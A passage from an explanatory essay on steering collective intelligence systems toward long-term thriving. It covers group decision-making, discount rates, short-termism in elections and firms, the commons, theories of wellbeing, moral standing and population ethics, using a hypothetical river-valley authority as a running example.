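# Collective intelligence for the long-term thriving of life

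## What is a collective intelligence system, and what would it mean to aim one at the thriving of life?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, reach decisions or build up knowledge, often better than its members could alone. Psychologists, economists, biologists, political theorists and computer scientists study it, and apply the term to ant colonies, flocks of pigeons, juries, firms and states. Malone and Bernstein, in *Handbook of Collective Intelligence*, list families, armies, countries and companies among its oldest forms, and describe groups of people and computers connected by the internet as a recent one. A *collective intelligence system* is an arrangement of people, rules and often machines through which a group senses, judges, decides and corrects itself.

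Collective intelligence systems have fed cities, eradicated smallpox and written encyclopedias, but much of their effort goes into results that people can measure within a quarter, a year or an electoral term. Aiming one at the thriving of life would mean directing it to serve the wellbeing of people and other living things over a far longer period. Working out what that would take requires understanding how these systems work. It also requires distinguishing how well a group achieves its goals from which goals it has, because the word "intelligence" tends to blur the two.

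### The working parts

*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) compares groups with individuals as processors of information, mostly using animal examples. It lists four resources that both have: the information they take in, their states (which include memory), the processes that transform information, and the actions available to them. For a human institution, it helps to split the processes into pooling judgments and deciding, and to add a sixth part, correction, which is not on the paper's list. A parliament, a market and Wikipedia have all six parts, in very different forms.

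| Part | Parliament | Market | Online encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Members hear from voters; committees question witnesses | Buyers and sellers notice local shortages, costs and wants | Readers and editors spot gaps, errors and new events |
| Pooling judgments | Debate, committee reports, bargaining between parties | Bids and offers combine into a price | Editors merge their contributions and argue over wording |
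| Memory | Statutes, records of debates, permanent staff | Contracts, ledgers, past prices, the know-how of firms | The articles and the saved history of their edits |
| Decision | A vote | No single decision; each trade settles one small question | Rough consensus, with administrators for stubborn disputes |
| Action | Ministries spend, regulate and enforce | Firms produce, ship, hire and close | The page changes for every reader |
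| Correction | Elections, court rulings, amendment and repeal | Losses, bankruptcy, new competitors | Another editor reverts or rewrites |

A group's most obvious advantage is in sensing. It takes in everything its members take in, so a herd with many half-attentive lookouts can detect a predator that one animal would miss. The advantage shrinks when all the members look in the same direction.

Pooling combines many people's estimates into one judgment. If *n* people estimate a quantity with independent errors that centre on the truth and have variance σ², the average of their estimates has variance σ²/*n*. A hundred people who are each typically off by 10 units will together be off by about 1. This improvement depends largely on independence. If the errors share a correlation ρ, perhaps because everyone trusts the same expert, the variance becomes σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With ρ at 0.2, the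 same hundred people are off by about 4.6, and adding more people cannot reduce the error below about 4.5.

Memory is arguably the most important part for any long-term aim. An individual's memory ends with the individual, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, while a group can keep information indefinitely by sharing and copying it. But the group has to keep copying it. An archive that nobody funds or reads is no longer part of the system, even if its documents survive.

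A decision commits the group to one option. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote can be right more often than the individual voters. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Groups must also make decisions when their members want different things. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a rule that many animal groups follow when moving. The group averages its members' preferred directions when the disagreement is small, and follows a leader or splits up when it is large.

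When people act together, their options multiply. If ten farms can each choose among three irrigation schedules, they have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint schedules, including some in which they take turns and nobody's well runs dry. Finding a good one takes time and discussion, and every farm has a reason to free-ride, or enjoy the benefit while others bear the burden.

A system can correct an error only if someone with the power and motive to fix it learns about it. Encyclopedia editors can undo vandalism in minutes, a firm learns of a bad product within a season, and voters may wait years to remove a government. In all three cases, the people who reveal the error tend to be present and affected by it. Markets respond to what buyers want and parliaments to what voters want, but people who will be born in 2150 can't yet buy or vote.

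### What a test of group ability measures

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and from this pattern psychologists infer a general factor of intelligence, *g*. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have a measurable counterpart, *c*, which they defined as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks.

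They ran two studies with 699 people. In one, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many related scores, found one factor that accounted for 43 per cent of the variance, against 18 per cent for the next. A group's score on this factor, *c*, correlated at 0.52 with its success at checkers, whereas the average intelligence of its members did not significantly predict that success. In the other study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variance. Groups tended to have a higher *c* when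 their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when a few people did not dominate the conversation, and when they had a larger share of women. The emotion-reading scores largely explained the last effect.

The finding attracted wide attention and a long dispute. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the performance on many tasks. They added that groups making little effort could have inflated the correlation between tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support that explanation. Results also conflict for groups that communicate only by text. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a follow-up by the original team, reports a first factor that explains 41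 per cent of the variance in such groups, while LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reports no general factor.

Findings on *c* differ a good deal depending on who ran the study. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) gathered 19 samples and found that Woolley's team and its associates had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed in part or in full. Across 857 groups, *c* correlated with performance on separate tasks at 0.26, no better than the 0.28 the paper cites from older reviews for members' average intelligence. In the few *c* studies that measured both, however, average intelligence predicted almost nothing. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl and colleagues, 2021) reported strong support for a general factor from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. *High-performing teams* (Rowe,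 Hattie and Munro, 2024) objects that all 22 came from the team's own programme and that the analysis left out the published studies that mostly disagree. In its own small experiment, with 29 student groups, two factors fitted the data better than one.

More recent work asks when the factor appears and what it consists of. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave 105 pairs of people reasoning problems with single correct answers, and found a correlation of 0.65 between the partners' individual intelligence and their joint score. The problems were so close to ordinary intelligence tests that they were likely to favour that result, and pairs may behave differently from larger groups. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, now divide the general factor into collective memory,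 attention and reasoning. Groups do seem to differ in ability across a range of laboratory tasks, but nobody has yet convinced independent researchers that this ability is a single thing distinct from the members' own intelligence. An earlier comparison of experiments, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, found the single factor only for well-structured tasks, those with a clear route to one right answer. This limits its relevance to long-term government, because few public questions about the next two centuries are of that kind.

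Even if the dispute were settled entirely in favor of *c*, a high score would not show what ends a group serves, because the researchers choose each task and decide what counts as doing well at it. A gang of poachers and the wardens who pursue them could have the same score. This limit applies even to the moral-judgment exercise, which the researchers scored by their own standard and whose outcome affected nobody outside the room.

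Some frameworks list the goal as a separate component. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024) uses one in which a collective consists of staff, a goal, a motivation and a process. The goal in that paper is an advantage over an adversary, but much the same staff and process could pursue a different one. In an essay for Sitra, a Finnish public fund, Geoff Mulgan, a former head of policy in the British prime minister's office, uses Martin Luther King's phrase "guided missiles but misguided men" to describe the gap between ability and aim.

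### A river valley and its yearly accounts

Imagine an authority that runs a river valley with a town, farms, a fishery and a wetland. A ministry judges it each year on the valley's income. Raising that income is the authority's *objective*, the result that somebody built it or rewards it to bring about. Income is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something people value but find hard to measure, here how well life goes in the valley. It is a reasonable proxy, because poor towns have worse clinics and an authority without money cannot repair a flood bank.

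Now suppose the authority can drain the wetland for crops, which would add 2 million a year. After 20 years the fishery, which has lost its nursery, begins to decline, and floods that the wetland once absorbed reach the town. Together these cost 3 million a year. The drainage looks like a success in each of the first twenty annual reviews. After that, income is 1 million a year lower than it would have been without the drainage, but a ministry that compares each year with the last sees one bad year and then no further change. If every year's money counts equally, the running total turns negative after year 60 and reaches minus 140 million by year 200, long after the officials who approved the scheme have retired with good records. The engineers may have been excellent, but more skill would only have helped them drain the wetland faster. The mistake was *short-term optimisation*, which means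 choosing whatever most improves a measure that people can read soon, regardless of what happens later.

*Thriving*, which many writers call flourishing, means doing well over a whole life or a long period. Philosophers disagree about what thriving is and about which beings have *moral standing*, meaning that their good counts for its own sake. We can see what "long-term" and "life" add to the aim without settling either question. "Long-term" brings in future generations, who cannot vote, trade or complain today. Over 200 years, or about eight generations, they are nearly everyone the authority affects. "Life" brings in the fish and the wetland birds, whose condition enters the accounts only when it changes the catch or draws paying visitors.

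To serve the valley over 200 years, the authority would need a new objective. Adding it to the charter would be easier than changing the authority's working parts, which all currently suit the yearly review. The authority would have to measure groundwater, soil, silt and spawning fish as well as receipts. It would have to consult people who know how the river changes over long periods, and someone would have to speak for future residents without being able to check with them. Its records of floods and failed schemes would have to survive and stay in use through about fifty four-year terms of office. It would have to treat decisions that successors can reverse, such as a fishing quota, differently from those they probably cannot, such as building houses on the drained wetland. Some actions, especially maintenance, would need money that a hard-pressed successor could not quietly divert.

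Correction would be the hardest part to rebuild. The authority learns within a year whether income rose, but the harm from draining the wetland takes two decades to appear. It would therefore need early signs, such as counts of young fish, and a duty to act on them before the losses arrive. It would also need a way to revise its objective, since people in the valley may learn in year 90 that those who wrote the charter misunderstood what was good for the valley. But a charter that anyone can rewrite gives little protection against a government that wants quick income.

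### Three routes

Proposals for closing the gap between such an authority and the one the valley needs follow three broad routes, and many combine them.

One is to reform existing institutions. In the valley this might mean keeping the authority but changing its accounts, its terms of office and the body that reviews it. In a short talk, *The Importance of Collective Intelligence in a Sustainable Future* (2021), the philosopher John Danaher borrows the management scholar Thomas Malone's list of structures that people have used to solve problems together, which includes hierarchies, democracies, markets and communities held together by informal norms. Modern societies blend these, and Danaher expects different problems to need different blends. He also suspects that mature democracies are getting less and less from their usual remedies of extending the vote and increasing transparency. He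 admits that the talk does not defend its arguments rigorously.

If that suspicion is right, reform may not be enough, which is the case for building new institutions. In *Big Mind*, Mulgan calls for new professions and institutions as well as new ways of thinking. The valley might get a trust that owns the wetland on behalf of future residents, or a guardian with the power to delay irreversible projects. Other designs cover whole societies or even the planet. A new institution starts without the old one's habits, but also without its tax base, its legal powers or the trust of the people it would govern.

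The remaining route is to build machines that help groups decide. Danaher would treat AI as a partner inside collective structures, partly for an economic reason. He relies on Joseph Tainter's theory that complex societies collapse when each further investment in solving problems uses more resources than it returns, and that they avoid this only through breakthroughs that let them solve problems with fewer resources or better results. AI might be such a breakthrough. It could in principle assist collective memory, attention and reasoning, which *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes as essential to a capable group. For the valley, that could mean a searchable record of every flood, an alarm when young fish grow scarce, and a model that traces the effects of drainage over two centuries. But an authority that still answers to the yearly review would use the same model to pick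 the next wetland to drain.

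## Why do capable institutions favour the short term?

A longer review period might not have saved the valley's wetland, because officials looking two centuries ahead would still have had to weigh a loss in year 150 against a gain this year. The usual way of comparing the two makes the loss look tiny. Elections, share prices and competition can also lead institutions to favour the near future, though the evidence for each is uneven.

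### Discounting

A *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which a later benefit or harm counts for less than a present one. At a rate *r*, the present value of a sum that arrives in *t* years is that sum divided by (1 + *r*)ᵗ. Damage of 1 million a century from now has a present value of about 370,000 at 1 per cent, 52,000 at 3 per cent and 7,600 at 5 per cent. An agency that uses 5 per cent would refuse to spend 10,000 today to prevent that damage.

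If the valley's yearly gain of 2 million from drainage and its later yearly loss of 3 million both continue indefinitely, the scheme produces a net gain of about 17 million at a discount rate of 5 per cent and a net loss of about 46 million at 1 per cent. It breaks even at just over 2 per cent, so officials using a higher rate could approve it even if they forecast every flood correctly.

Many governments base their rate on the Ramsey formula:

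*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich; if η is 2, it matters a quarter as much. The product η*g* discounts later money because later people will probably be richer. If they turn out to be poorer, *g* is negative and η*g* gives their money extra weight. The remaining term, δ, is the rate of *pure time preference*, which discounts wellbeing itself merely because it comes later. With δ at 1.5 per cent, wellbeing a century from now counts for 23 per cent of the same wellbeing today.

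The formula is named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who thought δ should be zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. He had no such objection to discounting money, which anyone can lend at interest.

Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, largely agreed. He set δ at 0.1 per cent, and only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3 per cent, his discount rate was 1.4 per cent, which *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes as much lower than the rates in traditional climate models. William Nordhaus, who built the best known of those models, argued in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that the case for drastic immediate cuts in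 emissions depended mainly on this low rate, and would fail under assumptions that matched observed interest and savings rates. His own model used a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2, which with 2 per cent growth gives a rate of 5.5 per cent. Damage of 1 million a century from now is worth about 249,000 today at Stern's rate and 4,700 at Nordhaus's.

Nordhaus makes a serious argument for discounting the future at market rates. A million invested at 5.5 per cent grows to more than 200 million in a century, while a project that returns 1.4 per cent turns it into 4 million, so future people should prefer the investment. But this works only if somebody leaves the fund alone for a hundred years and then gives it to the people who suffer the damage the project would have prevented. Interest rates also come from trades among people alive today, so although they are good evidence of how those people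 value their own later years, they are rather poor evidence of how much a life in 2150 should count.

A δ of zero is awkward too, because it can require very high saving. In Ramsey's model, the best amount to save each year, multiplied by the utility of one more pound of spending, equals the gap between present utility and the highest attainable utility, which he called Bliss. In his example, Bliss is 8 units. A family with an income of £500 a year gets 3 units from spending £200, and another pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, since 300/60 = 8 − 3. The family should therefore save 60 per cent of its income, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. A higher η lowers the saving required, because it gives more weight to the sacrifices of earlier and poorer generations.

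Economists disagree less about which discount rate to use than this dispute suggests. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2017) surveyed over 200 experts. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey formula when recommending a rate, but more than three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable. The valley's drainage scheme narrowly fails at 2 per cent and passes at 2.1 per cent.

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's analysis but also thought economists were much less sure which interest rate to use than their models implied. That uncertainty gives the distant future more weight. If 1 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely to be right, the expected present value of the million is about 189,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7 per cent. Discounting at the average of the two rates, 3 per cent,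 would give only 52,000.

### Selling the last fish

Discounting can also lead an owner to destroy something that would have produced income for ever. The mathematician Colin Clark worked out when this happens to animals in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973). Suppose a fish stock worth 100 grows by 2 per cent a year. The owner can catch 2 worth of fish every year indefinitely, but at a 5 per cent discount rate that income is worth only 40 today (2/0.05). An owner who cares only about profit would therefore sell every fish now for 100, which would earn 5 a year in the bank.

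The result holds only if the price of fish rises slowly enough and the last fish sell for more than they cost to catch. If the price rose by 3 per cent a year, the stock would earn as much as money in the bank, and the owner would have no reason to liquidate it. Boats usually have to search longer as a stock thins out, which can make the last fish too expensive to catch and leave some alive. Slow-breeding, valuable animals are in the most danger, and Clark applied the reasoning to blue whales.

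Clark's fishery is overfished even though it has an owner who faces no rivals and makes no mistakes. Secure property rights would therefore not save these fish, although economists often blame overfishing on the lack of an owner. To save them, the owner would need a lower discount rate, or a reason to value the fish that does not depend on their price.

### Elections

Voters can punish a government for a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether they also reward it for preventing one, using spending and voting records from about 3,100 American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief spending, such as payments for lost crops, from preparedness spending, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between counties.

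Healy and Malhotra found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but they could detect no reward for spending on preparedness. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party there, and they estimated that each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

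Several of the study's tests suggest that voters' preference for relief over preparedness is not simply impatience. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, and ignored collective relief such as debris clearance. Voters may simply notice a cheque more readily than a public service, whenever it arrives.

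*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that voters don't want prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent said the government should put prevention first, and 20 per cent said relief. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. Survey respondents can give answers that make them look good, so the study also examined real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-preparedness referendums that state legislatures put to them (82 per cent), compared with about 75 per cent of legislature-proposed referendums in general. But 11 is a small sample, and sponsors may have waited until after a flood to propose these measures.

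The two studies can both be right. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had done, whereas few voters hear about a levee that held. Politicians may also misread the public. A brief from the 2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that legislators typically expect people to care more about help after a disaster than about preparation. If so, better publicity could correct part of the electoral bias. It would do less for people not yet born, because the voters in these studies were weighing protection for themselves and their neighbours.

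### Companies

Managers of listed companies report earnings every quarter, and many admit that this affects their decisions. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 per cent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value.

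Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that such behaviour does much damage to the economy as a whole. In *Missing the Target* (2022) he argues that if stock markets were depriving companies of long-term investment, research spending should have fallen, but in the United States it has risen. Investors have also paid high prices for technology companies long before the companies made substantial profits. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at Chicago, notes in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics have complained of short-termism since at least the early 1980s. If they had been right, he argues, the neglected investments should have hurt profits by the time he wrote, but American corporate profits were near record levels.

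Executives know their own habits, so the survey is good evidence that managers sometimes sacrifice value to meet a target. It doesn't measure how much value they lose, and a project that one firm postpones may go to a competitor or a start-up. Roe and Kaplan have better evidence on the overall loss. But the long term in this debate means perhaps ten or twenty years. For a company with steady profits and a 7 per cent discount rate, earnings after year 50 make up about 3 per cent of its value. A stock market could price companies perfectly and still give investors almost no reason to think about the next century. Profits also leave out many of the harms companies do to other people.

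### Competition

Even a perfectly patient institution may be unable to wait if its rivals won't. Suppose four equal fleets share a fishery, and one leaves fish worth 100 in the water. A year later those fish have grown and are worth 120, but the fleets divide the catch equally, so the fleet that waited gets only 30. It would lose by waiting even with a discount rate of zero. Clark's owner would have left the fish in the water if the discount rate were low enough, so impatience and competition need different remedies.

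In *Crossing scales, crossing disciplines* (2010), the ecologist Simon Levin describes the same trap on a larger scale. He starts with the economist William Forster Lloyd's question of why the cattle on English common pastures were stunted and the grass worn bare. Each herdsman kept the whole gain from an extra animal but shared the damage with everyone else. Garrett Hardin later called this the tragedy of the commons. Climate change has a similar structure. A country that suffers 2 per cent of the world's climate damage gets 2 per cent of the benefit from each tonne of emissions it cuts, but pays the full cost of cutting it.

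Small groups can often escape the trap because members return one another's favours. Levin argues that this gets harder as groups grow, since each member has less reason to expect a favour back. Larger societies have relied on shared rules and punishments, but countries have no government above them to enforce such rules. Levin also points out that people often unite to compete with another group, which does not help when all groups share the problem.

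Rivals may also use their short-term gains to take over whoever holds back. *Balancing long-term and short-term strategies in a sustainability game* (Bertolotti and Roman, 2024) simulated players who could build sustainable industry, unsustainable industry or an army. Unsustainable industry multiplied faster, but each unit consumed one unit of a shared biosphere every turn, and if the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. Players with stronger armies could seize their neighbours' industry, so a player who built sustainably might not survive long enough to benefit. The chance of collapse depended on how plentiful resources were and on how players gathered and used information about them. The game's rules made unsustainable industry grow faster, so the simulation is not evidence that it does so in real economies.

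A firm or state can show some restraint without losing out to rivals when it has a comfortable lead, or when customers will pay more for careful production. Otherwise, its rivals need to face the same limits. Hardin called this solution "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Some voting rules have let groups in laboratory experiments restrain their greediest members in this way for the sake of their successors.

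### The case for short horizons

Short horizons also have advantages. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials can't rank every value in advance or foresee every consequence of a large reform. They do better to compare a few options that differ slightly from existing policy, try one, see what happens and adjust. Experience with similar steps helps them predict the next one, and they can correct a mistake before it grows large.

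Long-term plans go wrong in ways that planners may not discover for decades. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with orderly stands of spruce that would take most of a century to mature. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did much worse, partly because the planters had removed the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy. The foresters would have risked less by trying several methods on small plots.

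Plans also depend on successors. Ramsey assumed that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved, and that no disaster would destroy it. If each four-year government in the valley has a 10 per cent chance of raiding a fund for future residents, the fund has about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 200 years. For anyone deciding whether to pay into it, this risk works like an extra discount rate of about 2.7 per cent a year, even if they care about future people as much as themselves. Until someone finds a way to protect the fund, it may be sensible to spend the money on something useful now.

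Lindblom's method depends on timely feedback and on people who can complain. He thought that in a democracy most important interests have a watchdog, a group or agency that objects when others neglect them. Future generations have few watchdogs, and any that fish have can't speak from experience. Small steps can also add up before anyone sees the harm. If the valley authority drained a twentieth of its wetland each year, and the fishery showed no damage until 20 years after the draining began, the whole wetland would be dry before the authority got its first warning.

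## What counts as thriving, and whose thriving counts?

Even if the valley authority had no yearly review and could plan for two centuries, it would still have to decide what makes a resident's life go well, whether fish and reeds matter apart from their use to people, and how to weigh some lives against others. Philosophers have long studied these questions, and some of their clearest results are proofs that no rule can do everything people want of it.

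### Three theories of a good life

In philosophy, wellbeing is whatever is good for someone in itself. Wealth is not part of wellbeing because it is valuable only as a means to other things, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three families. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats this division as standard, but *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it and proposes a broader classification.

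Imagine a biologist who spends forty years restoring a wetland and wants above all for it to outlast her. She retires abroad, and the local authority drains the wetland a year later. Her friends keep the news from her, and she dies content. A hedonist would say the drainage did her no harm. A desire theorist would say her life went worse because what she most wanted did not happen. A list theorist's answer would depend on which goods are on the list. If achievement is one of them, she lost a large part of what she had achieved, but if the list includes only health, pleasure and friendship, she lost nothing.

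Each theory faces a difficulty. Hedonists have to say that a perfect lie is as good for the person deceived as the truth. Desire theorists have to say which desires count. Parfit gives the example of someone who meets an ill stranger on a train, hopes he recovers, and never hears of him again. It seems odd that the stranger's later recovery should improve the well-wisher's life. List theorists have to explain why an item on their list is good for someone who doesn't care about it.

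### How researchers measure thriving

A survey would have recorded the retired biologist as satisfied. Most large studies of thriving rely on such surveys because asking people how they feel is much easier than checking whether their lives are going as they believe.

The most ambitious is the Global Flourishing Study, a plan to question the same people every year for five years. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report the first round, which covered 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories. They define flourishing as how close someone's life comes to being good in every respect, including the surrounding community and environment. Their main index is narrower. It averages the answers to twelve questions, each scored from 0 to 10, with two questions each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

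Indonesia had the highest average, at 8.10, and Japan the lowest, at 5.89. The United States scored 7.11 and the United Kingdom 6.79. Including the two questions about money worries in the index moves Sweden up from 18th to 13th and India down from 12th to 19th. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against reading the averages as rankings, because people in different countries may understand the questions and the scale differently.

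In the study, people in richer countries tended to report more financial security but less sense of meaning. The researchers suggest that declining religious practice may explain much of the gap, and they do not claim that growth destroys meaning. People who attended services more than once a week averaged 7.67, against 6.86 for those who never went, though this comparison alone cannot show that attendance caused the difference. The average was flat at about 7.0 until age 50 and then rose to 7.36 among people over 80, whereas earlier studies, mostly of life satisfaction, had found that the young and the old did better than the middle-aged.

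We don't yet know whether today's young adults will recover as they age or carry their lower wellbeing through life. Interviewing the same people repeatedly could settle this, but many have dropped out. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.0 per cent of the original participants, who now include a sample from mainland China, answered the second round and 53.6 per cent the third. In Hong Kong, only 12.9 per cent answered the third. Those who missed the second round were about 41 years old on average, compared with 49 for those who answered it, so the study is losing many of the younger people it most needs to follow. Statistical weighting partly corrects for this.

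Governments need measures of more than how people feel. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, but its inventors never intended it to measure welfare. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wrote the latest official alternative, *Counting What Counts* (2026), for the UN Secretary-General. The report proposes 31 indicators, from healthy life expectancy and loneliness to homicide and the wealth of the richest 1 per cent. Some track stocks that later people will inherit, including buildings, skills, trust and natural assets. Such accounts would have shown the loss of the valley's wetland in the year it was drained, two decades before the loss reduced anyone's income. But a country that builds factories faster than it loses forests can appear to be getting richer overall, so the group adds separate indicators for greenhouse gases and biodiversity.

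The members could not agree on a single headline number to set beside GDP. They accept that any such number depends on value judgments about how much weight to give each part. Suppose a policy raises a country's income score by 10 points and lowers its health score by 6. With equal weights, the average rises by 2 points, but if health counts double, it falls by about 0.7. Statisticians could take the weights from experts, the public or patterns in the data, but each method has its own bias. Governments have not agreed either. According to a September summary (United Nations, 2026), some contributors want no headline number, some want a few and some want one. Consultations due to resume in November are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution.

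### Who has moral standing?

Every question in the flourishing index is about the person answering it, and none of the UN group's 31 indicators records how individual animals fare. The group recognises that the environment has value in itself but leaves open whether that value belongs to individual creatures or whole ecosystems. Philosophers defend at least four positions on who or what has moral standing.

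The narrowest view is that only human thriving matters for its own sake. Immanuel Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong mainly because it makes people crueller to one another. Someone with this view can still protect a wetland for the sake of fishermen, children and bird lovers.

Jeremy Bentham extended moral standing to all sentient beings, meaning those that can suffer or enjoy their lives, and Peter Singer did the same in *Animal Liberation* (1975). For Singer, equal suffering counts equally whatever the species. Coypu, herons and probably fish would qualify, insects might, and reeds would not.

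Paul Taylor went further in *Respect for Nature* (1986), arguing that every living thing has a good of its own. A reed feels nothing, but drought is bad for it in a way that rust is not bad for a bicycle, because the reed grows, repairs itself and reproduces. Taylor also argued that humans have no greater inherent worth than other living things, but he allowed people to kill plants and animals to survive if they kept the harm small and made amends.

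In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the American forester and ecologist Aldo Leopold judged actions by whether they preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", which includes soils and waters as well as organisms. The philosopher Tom Regan called this "environmental fascism" because it seems to let people sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole community. Leopold's defender J. Baird Callicott replied that duties to the land add to older duties to people rather than replace them.

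People who hold these positions can rank the same options differently. Suppose someone releases coypu, large South American rodents that eat reed roots and burrow into flood banks, into the wetland. The authority can trap and kill all 5,000 of them at a cost of 1 million. It can give them contraceptives at a cost of 4 million, which kills none, but half the reeds will be lost before the population falls. Or it can leave them alone, and they will destroy the reedbeds within 30 years.

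| Who or what has standing | Likely order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Cull, contraception, leave alone | A cull is the cheapest way to protect the fishery and the town |
| All sentient beings | Contraception first; the other two depend on numbers | The suffering of coypu counts alongside that of fish and birds |
| All living things (Taylor) | Contraception or leave alone; cull last | People should not take sides among wild organisms, but they brought the coypu and owe some repair |
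| Ecosystems (Leopold) | Cull, contraception, leave alone | The coypu threaten the community they live in |

For someone who counts all sentient beings, the choice between culling the coypu and leaving them alone may depend on how much a fish's death matters compared with a coypu's, which nobody knows. If losing the reeds would starve 200,000 fish, and a fish's death counts for a hundredth of a coypu's, the fish deaths matter as much as the deaths of 2,000 coypu, and the cull does more harm than it prevents. If a fish's death counts for a tenth, they matter as much as the deaths of 20,000 coypu, and the cull looks right.

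The top and bottom rows agree only because the wetland is useful to people. If the fishery closed and the town moved uphill, people who care only about humans might leave the coypu alone, while Leopold's followers would still want the cull. The UN group's chosen measure, the biodiversity intactness index, is closer to Leopold's view than to Singer's. It estimates how abundant an area's original species still are, so a successful cull would raise it even if the coypu died painfully.

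### Adding up lives

An authority that has decided who counts must also compare futures with different numbers of people. Suppose it could score each life, with zero for a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and add up the scores. A valley of 10,000 people at 80 each totals 800,000. A valley of a million people at 1 each, whose lives are only just worth living, totals 1,000,000 and so ranks higher. Parfit called the general result the *repugnant conclusion*: for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

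Using the average avoids this result but produces a worse one. If 1,000 people live in torment at −100, adding another 1,000 at −90 raises the average to −95, so creating more tormented people would count as progress.

Parfit also reached the repugnant conclusion without starting from totals. Suppose another 10,000 people, at 40, are added to the 10,000 at 80, but live in a separate valley and take nothing from the first group. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the newcomers have good lives and nobody loses. If all 20,000 people were then at 65, that would seem better, because the average would have risen from 60 and the inequality would be gone. So 20,000 people at 65 seem to be no worse than 10,000 at 80. Repeating these steps enough times leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

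One way to block this is to count a life as an improvement only if it scores above some threshold, say 10. The million people at 1 then contribute −9 each. But adding 1,000 people at 3, whose lives are worth living, lowers the total by 7,000, while adding 100 people at −50 lowers it by only 6,000. By this rule, adding the 100 miserable lives is better. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the *sadistic conclusion*.

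Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that the trouble does not come from a poor choice of formula. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he showed that no way of ranking populations can satisfy five modest conditions. Roughly, they are:

- Of two populations of the same size, one is better if its members are all equally well off and each is better off than anyone in the other.
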